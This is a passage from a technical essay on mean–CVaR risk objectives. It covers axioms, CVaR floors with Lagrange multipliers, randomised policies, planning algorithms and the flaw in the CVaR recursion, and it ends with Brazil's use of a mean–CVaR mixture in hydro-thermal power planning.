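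In general, each rearrangement cuts the range of returns within the tail and within the body by at least half. After enough of them, only the tail average and the body average matter, and these determine the mean and CVaR. Han and colleagues prove that if the score is also coherent, it must be the mixture, with some w from 0 to 1.

They defend the focus on a shared event by asking which combinations of risks should worry a regulator. They consider combinations whose average loss doesn't converge to its expected value however many positions one adds, and they require that a stronger tendency to move together never make a combination safer. Under these conditions, they prove that each dangerous pair must share a tail event at some level.

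Blier-Wong and colleagues instead begin with a fairness axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation. Two institutions must take on two losses, one each, and a fair coin decides who gets which. Before the toss, they can agree on a payment between them that depends on the result. The axiom requires that the best such agreement reduce each institution's risk to the average of the two losses' separate risks, so that deciding by chance need not add any risk.

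CVaR satisfies the axiom because the payment can line up the thresholds of the two losses. The mean satisfies it because the payment adds as much to one side of the coin as it takes from the other. An average of CVaRs at two different levels does not satisfy it. Blier-Wong and colleagues give the example of a sure loss of 0 and a loss that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The best payment is 0.5 for CVaR at α = 50% and 1 for CVaR at α = 25%, so no single payment removes the extra risk at both levels.

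The four remaining requirements are risk aversion when ranking more and less variable losses, a risk of c for a certain loss of c, monotonicity, and positive homogeneity. The only measures that satisfy all five are mixtures of the mean with CVaR at a single level, including the worst case as the limit when α shrinks to zero. Other spectral measures, which need more than one threshold, do not satisfy all five.

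### Prudence and the rare enormous gain

Neither set of axioms determines w, but adding one more axiom, Prudence, sets it to 1. In terms of returns, Prudence requires that if a sequence of models approaches the true distribution, the scores under the models not stay above the true score in the limit. Ruodu Wang and Ričardas Zitikis introduced it in 2021 for regulators, who must rely on models that banks fit to data and don't want errors in those models to understate the risk.

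Blier-Wong and colleagues show that adding Prudence to their axioms leaves only CVaR. Han and colleagues reach the same result from concentration aversion without assuming coherence. Their proof uses a gain that becomes larger and rarer.

In the simplest version, a policy returns n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, the probability of a gain approaches 0 and the policy becomes almost indistinguishable from one that always returns 0, but its mean is 1 for every n. At α = 5%, its CVaR is 0 for every n ≥ 2, because the worst 5% of outcomes are all 0.

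| Policy | Probability of a gain | Mean | CVaR | Mixture at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| n = 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| n = 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The limit: always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture gives the policy a score of 1 − w at every n but gives its limit a score of 0, so prudence fails at every w below 1.

This is a practical weakness for a regulator. Suppose a bank holds a position that, like policy A, loses 100 with probability 5% and otherwise breaks even. If the regulator sets the bank's capital by the mixture at w = 0.5, the requirement is 52.5. The bank then adds a contract that pays 105 million with probability one in a million, and only when the loss doesn't occur. The contract raises the mean by 105 and the mixture by 52.5, so the requirement falls to zero, even though the bank is still as likely to lose 100 and its creditors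 are almost exactly as exposed as before. Under CVaR alone, the requirement stays at 100.

This objection rests on surplus invariance, the requirement that profits not affect the capital, which CVaR satisfies only in part. Santos and colleagues prove that the worst possible loss is the only coherent, comonotonic additive measure that satisfies it fully. But CVaR violates it only when there are too few losses to fill the tail, whereas the mixture lets every profit reduce the capital. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep w at 1.

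A designer choosing a policy, by contrast, wants ordinary profits to count, because ignoring them ties A with B and keeps the machine in C switched off. Under these axioms, prudence rules out any credit for outcomes outside the tail, so a designer who uses the mixture has to give up prudence.

The drawback of doing so is small if returns have a modest upper limit. In the betting game of Rigter and colleagues, where the limit is 100, an event with a probability of one in a million can add at most 0.0001 to the mean. The sequence in the example can't continue past n = 100, and the mixture then satisfies the corresponding requirement for bounded returns.

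If returns have no such limit, the designer should be as careful about rare gains as about rare losses. A simulator bug that occasionally gives an enormous reward can make a worthless policy look excellent under the mixture, while CVaR at 5% is unaffected by that reward. Checking how much of a policy's mean comes from its best few episodes would reveal the problem, provided that the sample includes one of these rewards. A sample of 400 episodes will miss a gain that has a one-in-a-million chance per episode 99.96% of the time.

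## Maximising the mean under a CVaR floor

The mixture trades losses in the tail against gains in the body at a fixed rate. A designer who considers some tail losses unacceptable at any rate can set a limit instead, and maximise the mean among the policies that respect it:

maximise E[R] subject to CVaR_α(R) ≥ b.

The number b is the CVaR floor. At α = 5%, a floor of −10 excludes policies A and B, whose CVaR is −100, and leaves C and D. D has the higher mean, so the operator runs the machine. A floor of −0.5 also excludes D, so the machine stays off.

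### The frontier

A policy lies on the mean–CVaR frontier if no other available policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Each policy on the frontier maximises the mean when the floor is set to its own CVaR. Raising the floor moves the solution along the frontier, from the policy with the highest mean towards the one with the highest CVaR.

In the single-stage bet from the previous section, a stake of x out of 5 units has a mean of 5 + 0.95x and a CVaR of 5 − x, so the frontier is a straight line. No weighting of mean against CVaR selects a moderate stake, but with a CVaR floor of 3 the player stakes 2 units. Similarly, an investor who can accept a CVaR 10 percentage points below the safe rate puts a little over 38% of the money into the normally distributed portfolio, whose CVaR is about 26 points below that rate.

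### When a floor, a target and a weight agree

An investor can also fix a target for the mean and maximise CVaR subject to it. In *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) extended the threshold formula to problems with limits on CVaR, and showed that the floor, the target and the weighted sum trace the same frontier under certain conditions. Feng (2011) restates these conditions in *Coherent Distortion Risk Measures in Portfolio Selection*. In terms of returns, the mean and CVaR must be concave functions of the portfolio, and the set of permitted portfolios must be convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted portfolios is also permitted.

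Portfolios usually meet these conditions because CVaR is superadditive and positively homogeneous. An equal mix of two portfolios has the average of their means and at least the average of their CVaRs. This mix lies on or above the straight line between them, so the frontier cannot bend inwards.

The link between the floor and the weight is a Lagrange multiplier, a price λ ≥ 0 on falling short of the floor. The constrained problem becomes the maximisation of

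E[R] + λ (CVaR_α(R) − b).

For a fixed λ, the term λb is constant, so this objective is equivalent to the mixture with w = λ/(1 + λ). The multiplier also measures how much the mean would rise if the designer lowered the floor by one unit. In the bet, the multiplier is 0.95 at every floor between 0 and 5, which corresponds to the critical weight of 0.487, where all stakes tie. The player therefore needs to know the floor as well as the multiplier to identify the right stake.

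Feng checked the equivalence on ten reinsurance contracts with 10,000 simulated scenarios. With a multiplier of 0.2 on the CVaR of losses at α = 5%, the best portfolio had an expected profit of 463,695 and a CVaR of loss of 1,815,641. Using that profit as a target or that CVaR as a limit gave the same profit and CVaR. A portfolio with a tenth of each contract collected the same premiums, but its CVaR of loss was 2,656,764 and its average loss was also higher.

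An investor can impose several floors at different levels of α. Feng shows that each floor then has its own multiplier, and that the multipliers become the weights in a sum of CVaRs. This sum is a spectral measure, like the mixture.

### Three options and one missing weight

The equivalence can fail when a designer chooses among policies, because the set of options may have gaps. The previous section gave the means and CVaRs of three policies, and no weight selects the third. The table gives return distributions with those values at α = 5%.

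| Option | Returns | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Risky | −10 with probability 20%, else +15 | 10 | −10 |
| Middle | −5 with probability 20%, else +6.25 | 4 | −5 |

On the plot, the middle option lies below the straight line from the safe option to the risky one, which passes through a mean of 5 at a CVaR of −5. A weighted sum of mean and CVaR is always highest at one end of that line. But a CVaR floor of −6 rules out the risky option, and the middle option has a higher mean than the safe one, so the designer chooses the middle one.

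If these were investments, an investor could put 60% of the money into the risky option and leave the rest idle. This would return −6 with probability 20% and +9 otherwise, giving a mean of 6 and a CVaR of −6, which is better than the middle option under the same floor. But a designer can't usually run 60% of a policy, since a car, for example, either takes the motorway or doesn't.

### Tossing a coin between policies

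But the designer can run the risky policy with probability p and the safe one otherwise. The mean is then 10p, as it would be for a blend, but the probability of losing 10 is 0.2p. As long as that probability is below 5%, the CVaR is −10 × 0.2p/0.05 = −40p.

| Probability of the risky policy | Mean | CVaR of the random choice | Average of the two CVaRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 1.5 | −6 | −1.5 |
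| 25% | 2.5 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 60% | 6 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 10 | −10 | −10 |

To meet the CVaR floor of −6, the designer can run the risky policy in at most 15% of episodes, which gives a mean of 1.5. At p = 25%, the random choice already has the same CVaR as the risky policy but only a quarter of its mean.

Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves the general result that a random choice between policies never has a better CVaR than the average of their CVaRs. The threshold formula gives a short proof. For a fixed η, the quantity η − E[(η − R)₊]/α for the random choice is the average of its values for the separate policies. Each policy's CVaR uses the η that maximises this quantity for that policy, whereas the random choice must use a single η for all of them, so its CVaR can't exceed the average.

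Tselishchev's proof divides the tail among the policies. At p = 15%, the risky policy accounts for 15% of the episodes but 60% of the tail, since its losses occur in 3% of all episodes and the tail is the worst 5%. The mixture's CVaR equals the average of the policies' CVaRs when the policies have the same α-quantile. Tselishchev extends the result to all spectral measures, so under any of these measures, choosing randomly among policies can never beat the best policy in the mixture.

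Randomising can raise the mean slightly under a CVaR floor. The middle policy's CVaR is −5, one unit above the floor. Running the risky policy with probability 5% and the middle one otherwise lowers the CVaR to the floor and raises the mean from 4 to 4.3, the highest that any random choice among the three can achieve without breaching the floor.

In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) explain the contrast with finance by noting that a new policy changes the random process itself, whereas an investor changes only the holdings. They study policies that must meet lower limits on the mean and on CVaR, for payoffs that depend on the first target state reached or on the long-run average reward. With one kind of payoff, linear programming finds a suitable policy in polynomial time. With several kinds, the problem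 is NP-hard even if all the limits are on CVaR, because such limits can force the policy to be deterministic.

Randomness also matters during training, when a policy has to try different actions. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the CVaR of single-step cost in the long run. If the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin, every randomised policy close enough to the optimal one has a strictly higher CVaR of cost than the optimal policy. An exploring agent can therefore violate a tight floor even when the deterministic policy it is approaching meets it.

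### Learning under a floor

The standard learning method comes from Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, who credit Borkar and Jain with an earlier sketch of an algorithm for a similar problem. They minimise the expected cost subject to an upper limit on the CVaR of cost. In terms of returns, their method looks for a saddle point of

L(θ, η, λ) = E[R] + λ ( η − E[(η − R)₊]/α − b ),

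a maximum over the policy's parameters θ and the threshold η, and a minimum over the multiplier λ. After each batch of episodes, the program makes three updates:

- It raises η if fewer than a fraction α of the returns lie below it, and lowers η if more do. This moves η towards the α-quantile.
- It changes θ to make the actions in an episode more or less probable, giving each episode the weight R − (λ/α)(η − R)₊.
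- It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is below the floor, and lowers λ, but never below zero, if it is above.

The step sizes are largest for the threshold η and smallest for the multiplier λ, so η keeps up with the policy while λ changes slowly. Successful episodes affect the policy through the mean, whereas the standard CVaR gradient ignores them. However, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* found that an agent with a CVaR limit can still explore too cautiously.

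Chow and Ghavamzadeh also developed actor-critic versions, which learn an estimate of future costs and use it to update the policy at every step. To allow this, they added a running total of costs to the state. They proved that their algorithms converge to a local saddle point, but the proof for the actor-critic versions assumes that states are sampled in a different way from following the policy.

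The algorithms were tested on a problem in which a buyer must purchase an item before a deadline. At each step, the buyer either accepts the current price or pays a charge to wait, after which the price rises or falls by a fixed factor. The results are costs, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR of cost | Probability of reaching the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, mean only | 0.88 | 2.09 | 5.8% |
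| Policy gradient with a CVaR limit | 1.11 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| Actor-critic, mean only | 1.20 | 2.65 | 2.9% |
| Actor-critic with a CVaR limit, all updates at every step | 1.20 | 2.39 | 3.1% |
| Actor-critic with a CVaR limit, η and λ updated once per episode | 1.22 | 2.39 | 2.6% |

With policy gradients, the constraint lowered the CVaR of cost by about 16% and raised the mean cost by about 27%. The actor-critic methods did worse on both measures than the constrained policy gradient, even when they optimised only the mean. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the constraint in this experiment.

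### What the multiplier can guarantee

The gap in the frontier causes trouble for multiplier methods. Suppose the floor is −6 and a program finds the exact best of the three options for each λ. For λ below 1 it chooses the risky option, which violates the floor, so λ rises. For λ above 1 it chooses the safe option, whose CVaR is above the floor, so λ falls. The program alternates between the two and never selects the middle option. If it spends 60% of the time on the risky option, its average CVaR is −6 and its average mean is 6, but drawing a policy at random from its history would give a CVaR of −10.

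When the constraint is also a mean, this problem doesn't arise, because randomising averages both values and fills any gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that ordinary constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, so the multiplier method attains the best constrained value. It also gives an example with a gap, in which the agent must guard against the worst transition probabilities in a range. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value. CVaR is also a worst-case mean, and its adversary's choice depends on the policy, so a gap is not surprising here.

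Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid the gap by treating the threshold η separately. For a fixed η, the constraint is an ordinary mean of a transformed reward, so the multiplier method is exact if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint (Slater's condition). They then search over η. They prove that the whole procedure is exact if Slater's condition holds for all thresholds in a range around the best one.

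In the three-option example, the best threshold is η = −5, where the safe, middle and risky options score −5, −5 and −25 in the transformed constraint. With λ = 0.3, the middle and risky options tie at a value of 4.3, which is the true optimum. The search over η can still stop at a worse solution. At η = 0, the best randomised choice is the coin toss, with a mean of 1.5, and any small change in η makes the result worse. Both solutions are local saddle points, so the guarantee of Chow and Ghavamzadeh covers either one. Lee and colleagues also expect only a locally optimal solution in practice, and they leave open whether full duality holds without their extra condition.

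Lee and colleagues' constraint also differs from a floor on the return because it applies CVaR to the rewards of individual steps. An agent that loses a little at every step can satisfy it and still finish with a large loss. In four simulated navigation tasks, an unconstrained agent trained with PPO had violation costs of between 38 and 207 per episode, and their method reduced these to zero. The reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in one task and by about a third in two others, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in the fourth, where avoiding violations helped the agent do the task. Each update of η and λ requires a nearly optimal policy, so training takes a lot of computation.

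*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) keeps the floor on the whole return and adapts Chow and Ghavamzadeh's method to PPO to train policies for four-legged robots. To avoid waiting for an episode to end, it adds an estimate of the remaining return to the rewards from part of the episode.

The theory is simpler for investors, who can blend positions. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) proves that the multiplier method is exact for an investor who adjusts a portfolio over time under a limit on the CVaR of the final loss, again if some strategy keeps the CVaR strictly below the limit. Each multiplier has only one optimal strategy in this setting, so the ties in the betting example don't occur.

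### A floor or a weight

The main advantage of a floor is that ordinary gains can't compensate for a frequent disaster. With a floor of −100, a 5% chance of losing 1,000 is unacceptable however large the ordinary return, whereas under the mixture it becomes acceptable if that return is large enough. A rare enormous gain can't make a policy meet the floor either, but it can still determine which of the policies that meet the floor is chosen.

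This protection is weaker for losses rarer than α. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 gives a CVaR of −200 if all other returns are 0, but −100 if they are 125, because episodes without the loss fill the rest of the tail. A 0.5% chance of the same loss meets the floor even if all other returns are 0. A second floor at a smaller α would limit such losses.

Once a policy meets the floor, a better tail also does nothing to improve its ranking. Compare D with a policy that returns −90 with probability 5% and +55 otherwise. This policy has a mean of 47.75, only 0.30 more than D's, and a CVaR of −90, compared with −1 for D. With a floor of −100, the designer chooses this policy over D, whereas the mixture at w = 0.5 ranks D much higher. In general, an agent that maximises the mean under a floor will use all the tail risk the floor allows if that raises the mean even slightly.

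The floor may also be impossible to meet. If the only available policies are A and B, no policy has a CVaR above −100, so a floor of −50 cannot be met. A multiplier method would then keep raising λ, which moves w towards 1. At λ = 999, B's lead over A in the mixture is less than 0.05, so the objective is again close to a tie between them. Setting the floor at the best attainable CVaR avoids this, but requires finding that value first.

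Finally, someone has to justify the choice of floor. A floor is easier to discuss than a weight because it is in the units of the return, so an insurer can relate it to its reserves and a bettor to the money needed for the next month. But a small change in the floor can matter a great deal. Moving it from −1 to −0.9 switches off the machine in D and lowers the average return by 47.45 per episode. Solving the problem for several floors before choosing one would reveal such a jump.

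## Mean–CVaR objectives in planning and learning

After choosing a mixture or a floor, a designer still has to find the policy. Under the mixture, as under pure CVaR, the best action can depend on the return so far, so a program can't simply work backwards from state to state as it does for the mean.

### Fixing the threshold

For a fixed threshold η, the mixture is an expected utility with two slopes, and measuring returns from η gives a convenient form:

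J(R) = max over η of { η + E[f(R − η)] }, with f(x) = (1 − w)x + (w/α) min(x, 0).

If the state includes the running total, a program can maximise the expected value of f by working backwards as usual. It then repeats the calculation for other values of η and keeps the best result.

Suppose an operator earns either 30 or 0 in the first step, with equal probability. In the second step, the operator can stop and earn nothing more, or take a job that earns 10 with probability 80% and loses 20 with probability 20%. Let α = 5% and w = 0.5, so f has a slope of 0.5 above zero and 10.5 below it.

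With η = 0, the calculation starts at the second step. If the operator has earned 30, stopping is worth f(30) = 15. Taking the job brings the total to 40 or 10 and is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17, so the operator takes it. If the operator has earned 0, stopping is worth 0. Taking the job brings the total to 10 or −20 and is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−210) = −38, so the operator stops. The value at the first step is the average of the two cases, (17 + 0)/2 = 8.5.

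The best threshold is a quantile of the return, so it must be one of the five possible totals.

| Threshold η | After earning 30 | After earning 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | take the job | take the job | −0.5 |
| 0 | take the job | stop | 8.5 |
| 10 | take the job | take the job | −15.5 |
| 30 | stop | take the job | −106.5 |
| 40 | take the job | take the job | −180.5 |

The best policy takes the job only after a good start, with a mean of 17 and a CVaR of 0. Always stopping also has a CVaR of 0 but a mean of only 15, so CVaR alone would rank the two equally. An operator who maximised the mean would always take the job, with a mean of 19 and a CVaR of −20.

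Like static CVaR, the mixture is time-inconsistent, so the operator has to stick to the original plan. The job by itself has a mean of 4 and a CVaR of −20, so its mixture score is −8. An operator who earned 30 and then applied the mixture afresh to the remaining step would refuse the job. The job looks better when evaluated from the start of the episode, because even a loss would leave a total of 10, well above the tail.

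When a long episode has too many possible totals to try them all, the program can use a grid of thresholds instead. Lowering η by one unit below its best value reduces any policy's value by at most w, so a grid with spacing δ comes within wδ of the optimum.

### Distributional dynamic programming

Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running quantity in the state the "stock". Here it starts at −η, and after each step the agent adds the reward and divides by the discount factor γ. For example, if γ = 0.9 and η = 10, the stock starts at −10, a reward of 1 raises it to −9, and dividing by 0.9 brings it back to −10. The agent still needs 10 to reach the threshold because later rewards count for less.

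Their method, distributional dynamic programming, stores a whole return distribution for each combination of state and stock, where ordinary planning stores only an average. It comes with guarantees for objectives that meet certain conditions:

- If one set of continuations scores at least as well as another from every possible next state, it must still do so when chance picks the state.
- Discounting two returns by the same factor must not reverse their ranking.
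- For processes without a fixed end, a small change in the distribution must produce a proportionately small change in the score.

Every expected utility meets the condition on chance. The two-slope utility also meets the condition on discounting, because f(γx) = γf(x), and the condition on small changes, because its slope never exceeds 1 − w + w/α. The method therefore covers the mixture once η is fixed, but it does not cover the mixture as a direct objective. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that only expected utilities can meet the conditions on chance and small changes together, and neither CVaR nor the mixture is an expected utility unless η is fixed.

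The steep slope slows the calculation. In a discounted problem, the error bound is proportional to the steepest slope and shrinks by the factor γ each round. That slope is 1 for the mean and 10.5 for the mixture at w = 0.5 and α = 5%. At γ = 0.99, the mixture needs about 234 extra rounds to reach the same bound.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also maximise the two-slope utility if the designer replaces each reward with the change in f that it causes. In the example without discounting, a loss of 20 counts as −210 when the stock is 0, but only as −10 when the stock is 30. This method extends the redistributed reward that Muni and colleagues derived for pure CVaR.

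Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep-learning version, DηN, whose neural network takes the stock as an input. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach different specific scores depending on the starting stock. For the mixture, this suggests training one agent over a range of starting stocks, then searching for the best η.

### A budget for the adversary

The running total has no natural limits, which makes it awkward to store. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposes tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Its results are for costs, but the same argument applies to returns.

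In the worst-case definition of CVaR, an adversary can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α. Over several steps, the adversary's factors multiply, and their product must stay within this limit. At α = 5%, an adversary who makes one bad transition four times as likely has a factor of 5 left for the rest of the episode. Nested CVaR instead allows a factor of 20 at every step, or 400 after two steps.

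The remaining budget corresponds to a new risk level. If the current level is y and the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the level in that state becomes yξ. The CVaR at level y is the average over next states of ξ times the CVaR at level yξ, when the adversary chooses the values of ξ that make this average lowest. In the job example, the adversary doubles the probability of the bad start, which raises the level there from 5% to 10%, and multiplies the probability of the good start by 0.

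Chow and colleagues mention a formulation that combines CVaR with the mean. In such a recursion the weight on CVaR has to change along with the level. Collecting the terms for a state that received the factor ξ gives a new weight of

w′ = wξ / (1 − w + wξ).

The operator makes the same decisions as before. After the good start, ξ = 0 and the weight falls to 0, so the operator maximises the mean and takes the job. After the bad start, ξ = 2 and the weight rises to 2/3. The job then scores (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × (−20) = −12, so the operator stops.

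Chow and colleagues computed the recursion at a limited number of risk levels and interpolated between them, which made it practical for path planning on a grid with thousands of states. They presented the result as a globally optimal policy for every risk level at once.

### How the recursion goes wrong

This claim was wrong. Godbout and Durand report that Hau and co-authors published counterexamples in 2023 in which the method returns a suboptimal policy. The error arises when a program uses the recursion to choose actions as well as to evaluate them.

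For example, let α = 50%, and suppose an agent can accept a certain return of −8 or enter a game that begins with a fair coin toss. Tails ends the game with a return of 0. After heads, the agent chooses between a certain return of −10 and a gamble that returns −20 or +20 with equal probability.

Entering has a CVaR of −10 whether the agent plans to pay or to gamble on heads. If it plans to pay, every outcome in the worst half is −10. If it plans to gamble, the worst half is split equally between −20 and 0, which average −10. The agent should therefore accept the certain −8.

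The adversary first chooses the risk level y after heads, and the recursion then uses the best action for that level. Heads contributes y times the best available CVaR at that level to the overall CVaR, and tails contributes 0.

| Level after heads | CVaR if the agent pays | CVaR if it gambles | Value of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| 2/3 | −10 | −10 | −6.67 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

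The adversary can force a value no lower than −6.67, so the recursion assigns that value to entering and selects it over −8, although the true value of entering is −10. The calculation lets the agent change its plan for heads in response to each choice by the adversary, but in a real game the agent has one plan and the adversary makes the worst choice for that plan.

Giving the mean some weight doesn't remove the fault. At w = 0.9, the best plan after entering is to gamble, which has a mean of 0 and a mixture score of −9. The corresponding recursion gives −6.33, so following it again leads to entering.

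The threshold method avoids this problem because it maximises over both the threshold and the policy, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result. Here the calculation swaps a maximum with a minimum, which can raise the result.

Godbout and Durand analyse the discrepancy, which they call the CVaR evaluation gap, by treating the recursion and the true CVaR as two separate minimisations. They prove that the recursion's value is never below the true CVaR of the policy it evaluates. The two agree only if the risk levels assigned along different histories satisfy consistency constraints, which conflict in the earlier counterexamples. They also give a process in which no single policy based on state and risk level is optimal for every starting level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk target, as threshold methods do.

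### Costs in the long run

Some processes have no natural end, and their operators care more about bad days than about a bad total. For this case, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (Xia and Glynn, 2022) studies the CVaR of a single step's cost once the process has settled down, so the state doesn't need a running total. With the threshold η fixed, each step's cost c is replaced by η + (c − η)₊/α, and minimising the long-run average of the new costs is a standard problem. For the mean–CVaR objective, each step's cost is w times this transformed cost plus (1 − w) times c.

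Only a limited number of thresholds need checking, because the best one must equal some possible one-step cost. When each action in each state has a fixed cost, there are at most as many thresholds as state–action pairs. To avoid solving a full problem for each one, Xia and Glynn fix the threshold η at the current policy's quantile, improve the policy, then recalculate η. Recalculating cannot raise the estimated CVaR of cost, so a policy that looks better at the old threshold is better. However, the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

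*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* compares objectives in a machine-replacement problem. A machine passes through six states as it wears out. Keeping it costs more in each successive state, from 0 to 12 on average, and replacing it costs 15. Replacement is compulsory in the last state. Every cost has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives results for normally distributed noise, with CVaR taken over the worst 10% of periods.

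| Policy | Best for | CVaR of cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace only when compulsory | CVaR | 15.22 | 8.13 |
| Replace from the fourth state on | Mean, and CVaR + 0.3 × mean | 15.47 | 6.01 |

Compared with minimising the mean, minimising CVaR alone raises the mean cost by 35% and lowers CVaR by less than 2%. Minimising the weighted sum, which corresponds to w ≈ 0.77, gives the same policy as minimising the mean, without that small reduction in CVaR.

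There is so little to gain because the tail consists almost entirely of replacements under either policy. The transition probabilities imply that even the policy that replaces only when it must does so in about 13.6% of periods, which is more than the 10% in the tail. Without noise, both policies would have a CVaR of exactly 15. The policy that minimises CVaR runs worn machines for longer because replacing them less often leaves fewer draws of unlucky noise in the tail. An unavoidable disaster produces this kind of near-tie, and a modest weight on the mean breaks it.

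Learning was also easier with the weighted sum than with the mean alone. Over 30 runs of a million steps each, the learning program found the best policy every time with the weighted sum and 22 times with the mean. Adding CVaR to the objective doesn't always change the policy, though. In the study's energy-storage problem, one of the 216 possible policies had both the lowest CVaR and the lowest mean cost.

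### Brazil's reservoirs

Brazil uses a mean–CVaR mixture to help plan the operation of its national power system. The system relies heavily on hydroelectric dams, and water used to generate power this month is unavailable the next. Operators can save water by running thermal power stations, which burn fuel. If they save too little before a drought, the reservoirs run low, and the country may have to ration electricity, as it did in 2000–2001.

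The planning models, NEWAVE for the medium term and DECOMP for the short term, originally minimised the average cost of thermal generation and power cuts. CPAMP, a commission responsible for the models, wrote in *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias para internalização de mecanismos* (2013) that very dry years affected the plan only through their share of the average, so the plan did not guarantee protection against them.

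Operators had tried to correct this outside the models. From 2007, a government committee could order thermal plants to run even when cheaper power was available, but these orders did not set the market price. CPAMP points out that the extra generation also kept reservoirs fuller, which could lower prices in the following months and weaken the signal that power was scarce. In March 2013, Brazil's energy policy council ordered the commission to put risk aversion into the models themselves.

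The models now minimise

(1 − λ) × mean cost + λ × CVaR_α of cost,

where λ is the weight called w above. CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2025), a report by the technical committee that calibrates the models, gives this formula. The current parameters for operation and pricing are α = 15% and λ = 40%, written (15,40). A cost in the worst 15% of scenarios has a weight of 0.6 + 0.4/0.15 ≈ 3.27, while a cost in the other 85% has a weight of 0.6. A tail scenario therefore counts about 5.4 times as much as a body scenario, and the tail as a whole has 49% of the weight.

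Suppose that running a thermal plant now costs 100 in every scenario and avoids a larger cost later, but only in the driest 15%. A planner who minimises the mean runs the plant if the avoided cost exceeds 667. Under the mixture, this threshold falls to about 204. The drawback is that thermal plants run earlier and burn fuel in conditions where a plan based on the average would have used water.

### The mixture inside the recursion

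The models use the weights when they build the future-cost function, which estimates the later cost of leaving the reservoirs at a given level. NEWAVE builds this function backwards, stage by stage. Applying the mixture at every stage makes it a nested mixture, so the ratio of 5.4 holds only within a single stage.

For example, suppose that inflows in successive stages are independent and that a disaster requires two consecutive stages among the driest 15%. Its probability is 2.25%. A mixture applied to the total cost would give the disaster at most 7.4% of the weight, but a nested mixture gives it 24%, because the factor of 3.27 applies twice. Spending 100 to prevent the disaster is then justified if it avoids a cost of about 420, rather than about 1,360. Nesting therefore gives especially high weight to prolonged droughts, which are the main danger to a system with large reservoirs.

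Nesting also suits an operator who recalculates the plan every month, because with a static mixture, last month's plan could stop looking best even if nothing unexpected had happened. The operator who earned 30 and then refused the job had the same problem.

The models also use minimum reservoir levels, such as 20% of capacity in the Southeast and 30% in the South. These resemble a floor more than a weight, but they apply to stored energy, not to CVaR. NEWAVE allows storage to fall below them, but penalizes the largest shortfall at the running cost of the most expensive thermal plant.

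### Choosing 15 and 40

The technical committee looked for parameters that would make the models schedule roughly as much thermal generation as the reference storage curve, an existing safety guideline, requires at each reservoir level. The committee did not ask anyone how much extra cost a drier year would justify.

CT PMO/PLD simulated 2026 in four dry scenarios. Inflows were either 60% or 80% of the long-term average, and reservoirs started either as low as in January 2021 or as full as in January 2025. For each scenario, the committee compared the simulated thermal generation for the year with the amount the curve required. It tested α = 15% with weights of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%.

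A weight of 35% was the lowest to reach the target of meeting the curve in full. But the committee found that 40% came closest to the existing level of caution, which the government had asked it to preserve. This is unsurprising, since the existing models already used 40%. The simulations therefore support 40% as sufficient, but they don't show that it is the least costly sufficient weight.

A year earlier, the Electricity Sector Monitoring Committee (CMSE), which sets the parameters, had considered cost directly. The minutes of its meeting on 30 July 2025, *Ata da 308ª Reunião (Extraordinária)* (2025), report that (15,40) had the lowest cost of thermal generation among the pairs at least as cautious as the model then in force. This finding compares only those pairs, so it doesn't give the cost of caution relative to minimising the mean.

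The same parameters can have different effects in different models. Brazil plans new power stations using (25,35) in a version of NEWAVE that groups reservoirs together. By the formula, a tail scenario counts about 3.2 times as much as a body scenario, compared with 5.4 times for (15,40) in the newer hybrid version. Yet CT PMO/PLD found that, of the pairs it tested, (15,40) in the hybrid model came closest to the operating results of (25,35) in the grouped model. The tail has about half of the total weight in both cases, with 51% for (25,35) and 49% for (15,40).

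On 10 June 2026, the CMSE decided to keep both pairs for 2027. The Ministry of Mines and Energy (MME) note *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco* also reports that (15,40) has been in use since January 2025. The committee had postponed the decision from May so that the simulations could include power stations contracted in auctions that March.

The ministry's main evidence is a large fall in recent years in system service charges, which help pay for plants that run outside the usual cost order. It also reports less need for emergency orders to thermal plants and market prices that better reflect the cost of operation. Because the models changed over the same period as the parameters, these comparisons over time can't isolate the effect of the mixture. The ministry gives this as a further reason to leave the parameters alone, since the effects of the earlier changes would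 then be easier to observe.

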